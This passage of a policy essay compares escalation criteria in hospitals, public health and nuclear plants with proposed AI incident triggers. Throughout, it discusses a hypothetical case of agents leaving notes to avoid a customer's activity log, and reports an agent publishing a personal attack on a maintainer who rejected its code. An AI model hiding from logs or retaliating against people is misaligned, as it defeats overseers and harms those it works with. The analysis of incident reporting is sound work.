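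Studies of nurses give more reason to trust worry as a warning. In *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw and colleagues (2015) reviewed the research and found that nurses often described feeling worried before a patient's vital signs changed. They identified 37 signs behind this worry and grouped them under 10 headings. Almost all the evidence was retrospective, however. A nurse whose patient has just collapsed may remember having been worried, but nobody asks about the patients who worried a nurse and then recovered.

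Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, avoided this problem by asking nurses to record their worry on a five-point scale at the start of each shift, before anyone knew the outcome, and to record any later change. Across 31,159 records, each covering one patient for one shift, worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours.

Worry can be useful because vital signs do not show everything. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* gives the example of a patient with a heart attack who scores below 5 on the National Early Warning Score, a British scale based on vital signs, but has other symptoms that need emergency care. The paper also describes a Dutch worry score with nine indicators. Some are specific, such as changes in breathing, shivering or agitation, while others are much more open, such as a patient not recovering as expected or a nurse's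 own impression. Researchers have thus spelled out part of the catch-all clause while keeping open indicators for signs they could not specify.

AI companies could do the same with reports from engineers who are uneasy about a model. If several reports mention that agents avoid an activity log, the company can add this to its criteria. The comparison has limits, because an experienced nurse has seen thousands of patients and soon learns what happened to them. An engineer may have seen only a few serious incidents, and may never learn whether the notes in the shared folder would have led to harm.

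### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after her family repeatedly told hospital staff they were worried about her. Martha's Rule, which the National Health Service (NHS) in England began to introduce after a campaign by her parents, has three parts. Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Any member of staff can request a review by a different team if they think colleagues are not responding to a patient's decline. Patients and families can request the same review.

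The Martha’s Rule scheme received more than 19,000 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July 2026, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives a detailed breakdown of 13,481 calls up to March 2026.

| Caller | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
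| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward. Another 1,930 led to other changes in treatment, such as new drugs, scans or oxygen. Reviewers changed the patient's care after 58 per cent of these calls, or 19 per cent of all calls.

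NHS England also compared the calls with the hospitals' early warning scores, which use measurements such as heart rate and temperature. Staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls made from June 2025 to March 2026. In 81 per cent of these, the score was too low to trigger a review.

| Result of the review | Score would have triggered a review (439 calls) | Score would not have triggered a review (1,816 calls) |
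|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 21% | 14% |
| Other change in treatment | 62% | 55% |
| Advice only | 18% | 31% |

Calls that the score would have missed were more likely to end in advice alone, but more than two-thirds of them (1,248) still led to a transfer or a change in treatment. This is some of the strongest evidence that a catch-all clause can identify serious cases that fixed criteria miss.

In the other 439 calls, the score was already high enough to trigger a review, yet someone still thought it necessary to call. Staff may have been about to act in some cases, but in others they may have overlooked the score or been slow to respond. A route that does not depend on the usual team can therefore help enforce the written criteria as well as fill their gaps. The Larkfield customer with the altered invoice might have used such a route to insist that someone look into the server.

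Staff have to ask patients the daily question even when nothing seems wrong, so it worked somewhat like the regular search for unknown risks in OpenAI's 2023 framework. The question prompted 448 deterioration calls between June 2025 and March 2026. Reviewers changed the patient's care after 80 per cent of these calls, compared with 71 per cent of calls where staff had asked the question but something else prompted the call. The gap may be due to differences between the patients, but these calls do not look like false alarms from a routine check.

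These figures don't measure how many lives the rule has saved, because there was no comparison group and ward staff might have changed some treatments an hour later without a call. The data also leave out patients who deteriorated without anyone calling, so nobody can calculate the scheme's sensitivity as Sax and colleagues did for triage. NHS England advises caution about using the data to compare escalation methods. A three-year national research programme on the rule began in July 2026.

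### The cost in false alarms

The share of false alarms under Martha's Rule depends on what counts as a false alarm. If a call is useful only when it concerns acute deterioration and changes the patient's care, 81 per cent of calls were false alarms. But 3,340 of the calls that were not about deterioration raised other clinical concerns, including delayed tests and medication problems. Counting those as useful lowers the share to 57 per cent. Most of the rest concerned communication or non-clinical matters, or ended with staff directing the caller to another service.

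A critical care nurse, writing anonymously in Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), described one hospital that had run a similar service for six years. It typically received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people worried about a relative's condition. As the national scheme became better known, more people called about complaints and waiting times. The nurse supports the rule but wants the NHS to set clearer expectations, provide other routes for these concerns and support staff who take difficult calls.

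Martha's mother, Merope Mills, said in a statement from NHS England (2026) that the process was "not being overused". The national figures support her. Hospitals in England received 1,180 calls in March 2026 and admit about 1.5 million patients a month, which is fewer than one call per thousand admissions. In a pilot at emergency departments in seven NHS trusts, callers used the line only 69 times between September 2025 and March 2026, and the hospitals needed no extra clinical staff. One small team can still get many difficult calls when the national average is low, so the nurse and Mills may both be right.

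Any warning of a rare event will produce many false alarms. Romero-Brufau and colleagues recorded 169 serious events in 31,159 patient-shifts, or about one in 184. Suppose a worry score flags 80 per cent of the shifts before such an event and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the others. Nurses would then raise about 135 correct alarms and 1,550 false ones. Only 8 per cent of the alarms would be correct, even though the score is quite good.

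Such a score may still be worth having. If missing a deteriorating patient does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary review, a review is justified whenever the chance of deterioration is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. The alarms in the example exceed that threshold. But the calculation assumes that every false alarm does the same small amount of harm, and people who answer a dozen false alarms in a row may take the next alarm less seriously.

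For an AI company, the harm from a missed catastrophe is likely to be much more than 20 times that of a brief review, so it should accept many false alarms when an engineer requests a review. It should accept fewer when an alarm withdraws a product from every customer. Martha's Rule separates these two stages by letting a caller obtain a review while leaving treatment decisions to clinicians.

### The broken leg

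Calling a team about a patient with a normal score is one way to override a formula. Psychologists have studied such overrides since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl imagined a formula that uses facts such as a professor's age and academic subject to estimate a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema that night. But the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't include this fact, perhaps because broken legs are too rare among professors to appear in the data, but anyone who learns of it can see that he won't go.

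Meehl nevertheless thought that people should rarely overrule a formula. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost certainly prevents a trip to the cinema. Most special circumstances that people notice, such as a patient seeming unusually determined to recover, are less certain. Someone who overrules the formula on every such impression will often replace a good prediction with a worse one.

If a yes-or-no formula is right in 90 per cent of cases, people who override it improve its accuracy only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases they reverse. This standard is as demanding here as it was for the manager who could override a release rule. Calls under Martha's Rule do not have to be right as often, because an unnecessary review does much less harm than a missed case of sepsis.

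*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with those of a formula or other fixed procedure. The procedures were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the experts in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two did about equally well. More experience did not remove the experts' disadvantage, which was larger when they had information from interviews.

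These results are strong evidence against letting staff depart from a well-tested formula at will. But most of the studies compared how well people and formulas combine information on familiar tasks, and did not test who would first notice that a formula had stopped working.

### When staff resisted a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study that situation. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, they have had a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them, calculated by computer from public records. For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. Nobody noticed the fault at the time.

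De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later compared the scores staff had seen with the scores the software should have shown. Staff changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to disregard it.

The staff could do this because they had heard what the caller said, which the score did not take into account, and could look at a family's records themselves. If the score was high but both the call and the records suggested little danger, they had good reason to doubt the score, even if they knew nothing about the software.

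*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* uses the study to explain two errors that people make with automated advice: errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The report also notes that after the tool was introduced, a larger share of the cases that staff chose to investigate went on to receive services. This is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how well the tool would have done without staff, and families can receive services for reasons other than the accuracy of the original decision.

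The Pennsylvania study and the analysis by Grove and colleagues are compatible. A working formula usually combines familiar evidence better than people do, but people with separate evidence can sometimes tell when the formula is failing. The Pennsylvania staff would probably have done even better with the correct score. That study covers only one office and one fault, and staff resisted the wrong scores only some of the time.

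The fault also shows why individual overrides are not enough. Staff made better decisions about particular families, but the software kept showing wrong scores because nobody connected their disagreements. A company that lets engineers overrule a severity tier should therefore count how often they do so and look for patterns. If engineers suddenly start rejecting one tier twice as often, the tier may have stopped working, even if each engineer thinks their own case is an exception.

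### Known conditions and new ones

A triage scale's overall accuracy gives almost no information about how it handles rare new conditions. Suppose a scale is right for 95 per cent of familiar cases, and one case in a thousand involves something new. Its overall accuracy would be 94.9 per cent if it got every new case wrong and 95.0 per cent if it got every new case right. No hospital could detect that difference among ordinary month-to-month variations, even though the new cases might matter most.

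Collecting more of the same data would not solve this problem. Data from another five million visits between 2016 and 2019 would have made estimates of triage accuracy for strokes and heart attacks more precise, but would have included no one with COVID-19. Past results predict future ones only if the relationship between the signs and the outcome stays the same. SOFA's definition of kidney failure did not change in 2020, but a given total score came from a different mix of organ problems and no longer indicated the same risk.

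People who judge familiar cases accurately may also be less accurate with new ones. Nurses learn what should worry them from earlier patients, and a new disease may not produce the signs they have learned. Families may have an advantage because they know what is normal for the patient and can notice a change without knowing its cause. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) describes worry as a way to escalate care when other signs do not indicate decline. But the figures on Martha's Rule do not separate new conditions from familiar ones, and most of the patients probably had illnesses that doctors knew well.

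Researchers can roughly estimate how well a triage score handles new diseases by leaving a known disease out when designing it, then testing it on patients who have that disease. An AI company could similarly remove "enters a computer system without permission" from its severity scale, give staff the record of a real intrusion and ask them to rate it. This test would probably overstate how well the scale handles new failures, because staff may already have heard of intrusions. A scale that failed even this easier test would be unlikely to work for a failure that nobody had imagined.

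## Trigger rules tested on prepared scenarios

Hospitals can check a triage scale against the records of millions of patients, but no comparable record exists for AI incidents. Researchers can instead apply a trigger rule to a few chosen events, real or invented, and see whether it fires. They can include kinds of events that the rule does not list and that ordinary records may not contain.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

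Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, give the full version of the scheme that sorts incidents into "escalate", "alert" and "discard". Its purpose is to decide which incidents need an international response. "Escalate" means that governments should act together, and "alert" that they should share information or offer help. "Discard" means no international action, although the developer or national authorities may still follow up. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

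1. Did an AI system help to cause the event? If not, discard it. If the evidence is unclear, keep the case open and investigate.
2. Does the event belong to an excluded field, such as military use? The written criteria exclude none.
3. Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmed containment? Has a developer lost its confirmed ability to correct or shut down a system? If any answer is yes, escalate at once, even if nobody has come to harm.
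4. Does the event share a root cause with a recent one? If so, assess them together. "Recent" means about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar kind of use and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Has the harm in any single category reached Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)? If so, escalate.
6. Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading across borders in a way that needs action abroad or that nobody can reverse? If so, escalate.
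7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
8. Was there a near miss that would have reached Level 4, from a fault that other systems may share? If so, issue an alert. If not, discard the event.

The table gives the results for ten incidents.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Level 4 harm |
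| Grok users make sexual deepfakes | Escalate | Harm in many countries |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| Russian influence campaign | Escalate | Level 4 or 5 as a group |
| Russian network seeds AI training data with propaganda | Escalate | Level 4 or 5 as a group |
| An agent platform leaves its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| An agent publishes an attack on a software maintainer | Alert | Hazard that could grow |
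| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military use |
| School shooting in British Columbia | Discard | AI not a cause |

Two of the three discards seem to conflict with the written criteria. Gomez and colleagues discarded the targeting systems, the most severe case in the set, because they were military, but the criteria exclude no field. They also discarded the ricin plot, although nobody had established whether the accused used AI. If a model had helped make the ricin, the third criterion would have required immediate escalation. Gomez and colleagues do suggest adding a way to refer military cases elsewhere and a "hold for investigation" status.

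The case of the software maintainer is closer to a novel failure. The maintainer had rejected code from an AI agent, which then researched him and published a personal attack. The harm to one person rated only 2 or 3. Gomez and colleagues issued an alert under the eighth criterion because such retaliation could become severe if many agents did it. But that criterion covers severe harm that was narrowly averted, and here the agent had completed its attack. The assessors had to stretch the wording to respond to an unfamiliar event at all.

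### Deepfakes and chatbot harm

Thousands of people made the Grok deepfakes on the social network X in January 2026. No immediate trigger applied. The assessors grouped the images because they shared root causes, but even as a group they reached only Level 3 in the summary of results. The assessors escalated the group under the sixth criterion because regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations. Without grouping, each image would probably have ended in "discard", because one image usually harms one person in one country.

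AI Forensics, a research organisation, found that nearly 10 per cent of the content it recovered showed minors in sexual activities. This did not raise the severity rating, because the rating does not depend on who is harmed. Gomez and colleagues propose a higher rating when the victims belong to a vulnerable group.

The evidence on chatbots is harder to interpret. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users (some 560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have had these symptoms anyway, so the figure does not measure harm from ChatGPT. There were also lawsuits over suicides and reports of people in hospital. Usually nobody can tell whether a particular person would have become ill without the chatbot. Gomez and colleagues suggest asking instead whether a pattern of conversation leads to harm more often than normal.

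The assessors grouped these cases because several companies' models share a tendency to flatter users and reinforce their emotions. The grouped cases qualified for escalation because deaths are irreversible and people use the models worldwide. But most of the confirmed cases came from the United States, so the assessors inferred international spread from where the models were available.

The severity ratings are inconsistent. In their discussion of the tests, Gomez and colleagues rate both incidents Level 3 in several categories and Level 4 in none. But they rate the grouped chatbot harm Level 4 in their summary of results, and the grouped deepfakes Level 4 or 5 in another passage. The outcome is "escalate" either way, but it could have depended on the rating if all the harm had occurred in one country. The scale also has no measure for distress and no way to combine categories, so Level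 3 harm to privacy, rights and health together still counts as Level 3.

### Four causes of missed incidents

Gomez and colleagues trace many missed incidents to four features of existing rules, including California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

Many triggers require confirmed harm, but a developer may see that someone has stolen a model's weights and never learn what the thief did with them. The third criterion therefore applies before harm occurs if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists the choice between such precaution and a purely reactive approach as a point of dispute.

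Rules that assess each event alone miss harm that builds up. Grouping events helps only if someone connects them in time. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors linked the parts of the Russian campaign months or years after they happened. By then the scheme's time limits would have expired, and the scheme has no way to reopen an old case. Three of the four incidents in the campaign left no meaningful signal in any AI developer's systems, so developers would have missed the link even if they had shared all their data.

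Legal wording can also be impossible to apply quickly. To use the EU's clause on fundamental rights, for example, an engineer would have to know which legal duties applied and what counted as a breach of each. Gomez and colleagues want lawmakers and developers to agree on measurable substitutes before an incident occurs.

The last problem is that the rules are designed for discrete events, whereas harm from chatbots is ongoing and meets the sixth criterion for as long as it lasts. People will learn to ignore an alarm that never stops, but if they switch it off, they may not notice the harm getting worse.

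### Watching a standing condition for change

Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring ongoing conditions for abnormal change. Companies would first have to agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously to establish a baseline, and set limits. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, calls for such baselines for both deepfakes and psychological harm.

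Anthropic has published figures that could serve as a starting point. In a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, fewer than 1 in 1,000 showed a severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A trigger that fires whenever harm is present would have fired throughout that period, while one that fires when harm becomes more common could have drawn attention to the rise.

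Suppose Larkfield checks 100,000 conversations a week and normally finds 100 severe cases. If cases are independent, the weekly count will usually vary by about 10 in either direction. An alert above 130 would go off by chance roughly once a decade, and would catch a sudden 40 per cent rise in about four weeks out of five. If Larkfield checks only 10,000 conversations, it will normally find 10 severe cases. To keep false alarms about as rare, it would have to set the alert above 20, which the same rise would trigger in only about one week in twenty.

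A trigger rule can miss a gradual rise even with a large sample. If the rate grows by 1 per cent a week and Larkfield keeps updating its baseline, no single week looks alarming, but the rate doubles in about 70 weeks. Larkfield would catch this if it also compared each week with a fixed starting point. Someone still has to decide how much harm is acceptable at the start, and at present each developer in effect decides for itself.

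Baselines are little help in detecting a novel failure, because a company can monitor only what it already measures. Larkfield would have had no weekly count of notes about avoiding the activity log. Baselines are most useful after someone has recognised a new harm, when the company needs to know whether it is getting worse.

The evidence for these changes is limited because Gomez and colleagues scored the incidents themselves, using their own criteria. All ten incidents had already attracted public attention. The set includes no sample of routine faults, so the test cannot show how many false alarms the scheme would raise. As a stronger test, Gomez and colleagues recommend tabletop exercises, in which people from several organisations talk through a prepared emergency.

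### Four questions for any disease

The International Health Regulations require governments to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about events that may become international emergencies. They always have to report smallpox, wild polio, a new subtype of human influenza and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). For any other event of potential international concern, officials answer four questions:

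- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

An event is reportable if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. The rules, as published by the Bahrain Ministry of Health, explicitly include events of unknown cause and diseases on neither of their two lists. The questions therefore serve as a catch-all that still gives officials criteria to consider. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* notes that even an event that doesn't meet this threshold may fall under other reporting requirements.

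In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues asked the responsible national offices to judge whether ten fictitious events were reportable, and 142 countries replied. A panel of seven experts judged the same events separately. At least five of them agreed that five events were reportable and four were not, but the panel could not agree on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease.

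The typical office identified four of the five reportable events but correctly rejected only two of the four that were not reportable. One of the reportable events was a pneumonia that resembled SARS and had killed health workers. Officials widely agreed that it was serious and unusual but were divided over the risk of international spread. Because any two criteria are enough, most could still agree to report it. They found it harder to judge a local outbreak of bacteria that resisted every antibiotic. Most thought it was serious, but they disagreed on whether it was unexpected because resistance had been growing for years.

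Officials departed from the rule in 15 per cent of assessments, making a decision that did not match their own answers, and 64 per cent of offices did this at least once. They declined to report an event that met two criteria more often than they reported one that did not. If they had followed the rule strictly, the typical office would have correctly rejected only one of the four non-reportable events, without catching significantly more of the reportable ones. Overriding the rule made officials more accurate in this test, unlike in most of the comparisons between experts and formulas. But the four questions are much cruder than a well-tested formula, and the result depends on very few events.

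Officials knew they were taking part in a study and may have wanted to look cautious. In practice, a WHO audit found that national offices were not yet a major source of early information. Haustein and colleagues suggest that poor surveillance, slow communication within countries, and politics may explain this. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, only 5 per cent of respondents said they had ever decided not to report a possible emergency. One gave "maybe fear of its impact" as a reason.

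*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) describes a larger test that used real outbreaks. One investigator applied the four questions to 175 past events, using only information available at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The questions flagged 44 of the 46 events that were, but also 80 of the 129 that were not, so only about a third of the resulting reports would have concerned an international threat.

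This is good evidence that a rule can catch types of event it does not list. Nineteen of the 46 important events involved new pathogens. The questions missed only two important events, so they caught at least 17 of those 19. The test may somewhat overstate how well the rule works, because the investigator could recognise famous outbreaks and the sample left out events that nobody noticed. The answers on seriousness and unusualness were the least accurate, agreeing with the experts' later view only 50 and 58 per cent of the time. Edelstein and colleagues suggest tightening these two questions if false alarms become a burden, but note that leaving them open also helps the rules cover unforeseen threats.

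Governments have since revised the procedure. One change should help officials detect unknown outbreaks similar to SARS, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 (Munoz Tellez, 2025, *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*).

Gomez and colleagues considered novelty as one of 27 possible criteria for AI incidents but left it out. They reasoned that novelty was not enough by itself and that their criteria on patterns and near misses covered what mattered about it. But the pattern criterion can raise an event's rating only if the event resembles earlier ones, so it cannot raise the rating of an unprecedented event. The health rules do not treat novelty as enough by itself either, but they count it as one of the two "yes" answers they require.

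This difference would matter for the agents that left one another notes about avoiding a customer's activity log. Under the eight criteria, the result would probably be "discard", because the notes match no immediate trigger, follow no known pattern and have caused neither harm nor a clear near miss. Under a version of the health questions, Larkfield's staff would surely call the notes unexpected. They would probably also see a risk of spread, since other customers use copies of the same agent. Those two answers would be enough for a report. Nobody has tested such questions on AI incidents, and they could produce many false alarms, because models often do unexpected things.

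### The emergency director's judgement

American nuclear plants have a more open catch-all clause. Each plant lists conditions, such as a high radiation reading or the loss of power, that put it in one of four emergency tiers: unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. The standard industry scheme also allows the emergency director to declare any tier when, in the director's judgement, other conditions warrant it.

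The director must still judge that the event fits the tier's general definition. An alert, for instance, covers an actual or potential substantial reduction in the plant's safety. This definition does not depend on a particular cause, so it can apply to a fault that nobody has listed. It also includes potential reductions, so the director need not wait for an injury. Staff must still declare an emergency when the plant crosses a listed threshold, so the clause can only add emergencies. A developer tempted to release too early would also need a rule that lets judgment add to the listed triggers but not override them.

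Nuclear plants must be able to classify an emergency within 15 minutes of receiving signs that it has crossed a threshold. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long scored plants on their drills and real events over two years. The score is the share of classifications, notifications to the authorities and recommendations for protecting the public that staff completed accurately and on time. A plant that scores below 90 per cent receives closer scrutiny.

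A good score does not prove that staff can classify a novel event. If 20 of a plant's 100 scored tasks are classifications, and staff get eight of those wrong but everything else right, the plant scores 92 per cent even though staff misclassified 40 per cent of the emergencies. A drill's writers also normally decide the correct tier beforehand, so the drill mostly tests whether staff recognise conditions the writers had in mind. Testing the judgement clause would require an event that fits no listed condition, and graders might disagree about the right answer, as the health experts did over foot-and-mouth disease.

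### Planning responses instead of predicting threats

Even a trigger that fires correctly achieves little if nobody is ready to act. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should spend less effort predicting which AI threat will arrive and more building responses that would help against many. The paper points out that pandemic influenza topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

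A government can prepare for an event without knowing how likely it is. For example, officials can ask who would notice if a model copied itself to rented computers, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally shut the computers down. The answers would also help in other emergencies that require the government to stop a model.

Mengesha and colleagues chose scenarios from four areas: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They varied the scenarios within each area using three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations. They then asked whether each government capability would apply, whether officials could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what side effects it would have.

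In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. The ranking changed when only decisive measures counted, because mobilising institutions was decisive in just 4 per cent of scenarios and restricting a model's deployment in 32 per cent. Widely useful preparation may therefore not stop a particular crisis. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and members of the research team rated each one at most twice, so these figures mainly illustrate the method.

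Choosing scenarios can also bring back the problem of an incomplete list. Twelve of the fifteen scenarios that the United States once used for emergency planning concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Deliberately varying the scenarios reduces this bias, but people still choose which features to vary. A government also needs a trigger even when it has the capacity to respond. If it has the power to shut down rented computers, for example, someone must still decide that an unfamiliar event justifies using that power.

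*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that a public authority maintain a set of scenarios, and that AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file advance commitments stating what would make them act and what they would do. The authority could look for gaps between these plans before a crisis. The scenarios could include events that cross the usual categories, such as a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems. Mengesha finds no explicit triggers for such events in current company policies.

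Participants could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. This would add the penalty that voluntary frameworks mostly lack, but it would also give companies a reason to file triggers that are unlikely to be met. The authority would need to judge the quality of the triggers as well as whether companies acted on them.

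## Case records from public health, spaceflight and storm warnings

Officials may rate a real emergency differently from a fictitious outbreak, because calling a real event serious can commit a government to a vaccine order or delay a launch. Official inquiries and records from the time show what people did in five cases between 2003 and 2020 in which categories written in advance influenced who acted and how soon.

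### A pandemic scale that measured spread

When a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in Mexico and the United States in spring 2009, WHO ranked the threat on a scale with six phases. The top three depended only on where the virus was spreading:

- Phase 4: a virus of animal origin spreads between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community
- Phase 5: it sustains such outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region
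- Phase 6, a pandemic: it also does so in a country in another region

None of these phases measures how ill people become. Planners had mostly prepared for H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections, so they could assume a pandemic would be severe. H1N1 spread much more easily, but most patients recovered within a week without treatment.

WHO declared Phase 6, the top phase of its pandemic scale, on 11 June 2009. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, said the same day that she expected moderate severity, and a senior colleague had already told reporters that the top phase would not mean more people were falling seriously ill. But some vaccine contracts took effect when WHO declared Phase 6, whatever the severity. By the time vaccine was plentiful, public interest had faded in some countries, and trials had found that most people needed one dose instead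 of two. Some governments had unused stock while many populations elsewhere had little or no vaccine. The change in dosage would have produced part of that surplus whatever scale WHO had used.

WHO also lost trust. One of its web pages described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" until 4 May, when staff removed the phrase without announcing it. Critics accused WHO of changing the definition, and later of declaring a pandemic to enrich vaccine makers. An independent committee found no evidence of commercial influence in its report, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). If anything, WHO had delayed declaring Phase 6 until the spread was undeniable.

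A severity scale might not have done much better at first. Of 899 hospital patients in Mexico that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of those died. In August, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The midpoint of that range was about five times the later estimate. "Mild" is also a loose description of what happened. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide by August 2010, many other people died without being tested, and 87 per cent of Americans who died were under 65.

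The committee suggested cutting the scale to perhaps three phases, because the scale had more stages than different responses. It wanted to keep defining a pandemic by spread alone. Countries would measure severity separately, through hospital admissions, deaths and the strain on health systems, and practise on ordinary influenza every year. WHO moved to a four-phase scale in 2013.

The health regulations also gained a new highest alert level, the "pandemic emergency", in September 2025 (MIA, *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness*, 2025). This level does take consequences into account. The disease must be spreading widely between countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so, and it must require coordinated international action. H1N1 would have met the condition on spread but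 perhaps not the one on health systems. Because a high risk is enough, WHO can still declare an emergency based on an early forecast that proves wrong. The United States and a few other countries rejected the amendments (South Centre, 2025).

### Pneumonia of unknown cause

A pandemic scale is useful only once someone has found the virus. In 2004, after the SARS outbreak, China created a reporting category for cases that doctors notice before then. It covers patients who have a fever of at least 38°C, pneumonia on an X-ray and a normal or low white blood cell count, who do not improve after several days of antibiotics, and whose illness doctors cannot otherwise explain. If the hospital's experts cannot explain it either, the hospital must enter the case in a national online system within a day. The category is a catch-all because doctors do not have to recognise the disease before reporting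 it.

Doctors in Wuhan saw several such patients in late December 2019. Zhang Jixian, a lung specialist, alerted her hospital on 27 December, and the hospital informed the local disease control centre. *Early Transmission Dynamics in Wuhan, China, of Novel Coronavirus–Infected Pneumonia* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first four cases were identified through the category on 29 December. The next day, the city's health authorities sent hospitals urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause, and the notices leaked online.

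ProMED, a service that monitors disease outbreaks, soon spread the news abroad in its alert *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019). The alert included a Chinese newspaper's report that the patients had come from a seafood market. The newspaper also reported that hospital sources did not know the cause and could not conclude that it was SARS. According to Greek City Times (2023), the alert brought the virus to the attention of many doctors and scientists, including senior WHO officials.

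The category therefore gave local doctors a reason to report an illness they could not name. The online system was also meant to inform Beijing without relying on local officials, but it largely failed to do so. Myers (2020), in the *New York Times* article *China Created a Fail-Safe System to Track Contagions. It Failed.*, reported that hospitals deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the national system because they did not want to pass on bad news. The head of China's disease control agency reportedly learned of the outbreak from the leaked notices.

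*Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology, China, 2004–2013* (Xiang, Havers and colleagues, 2013) had already found that hospitals underused the category and reported inconsistently. One likely reason is that doctors never identify the cause of many ordinary pneumonia cases, so a hospital that followed the criteria strictly could file many reports about familiar infections.

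Nobody can say with confidence how much harm a few days' earlier notice would have prevented. A revised Chinese law, in force since September 2025, requires hospitals to report sudden outbreaks of unknown cause online within two hours. It also protects people from liability if an investigation finds their report was a false alarm. This removes one penalty for reporting, although local officials may still prefer silence.

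### Bonds that waited for deaths in a second country

The World Bank set up its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after Ebola in West Africa showed how slowly aid arrives. The next year it sold bonds. If an outbreak met written conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money, and the facility would pass it to poor countries. Otherwise investors would get their money back with interest. Ziady reports in *These bonds were supposed to help fight diseases like coronavirus* that a $225 million bond for influenza and coronaviruses paid more than 8 per cent a year, and a $95 million bond for coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases paid nearly 13 per cent.

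Investors wanted conditions that nobody could dispute or manipulate, so the terms relied on official counts of cases and deaths. Strohecker reported that an Ebola outbreak would trigger the first $45 million at 250 deaths and a larger payment at 750. At least 20 of the deaths also had to occur in a second country, outside the one where the outbreak began.

An Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo killed nearly 2,300 people between August 2018 and June 2020, about nine times the first threshold for a payout. But the scheme also required deaths in a second country, and Uganda recorded only a handful, too few to trigger a payment, so investors kept their money. This condition did what its designers intended, since the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* describes the scheme as a response to large outbreaks that cross borders. It also meant, perversely, that health workers who contained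 Ebola within Congo helped prevent the insurance payout.

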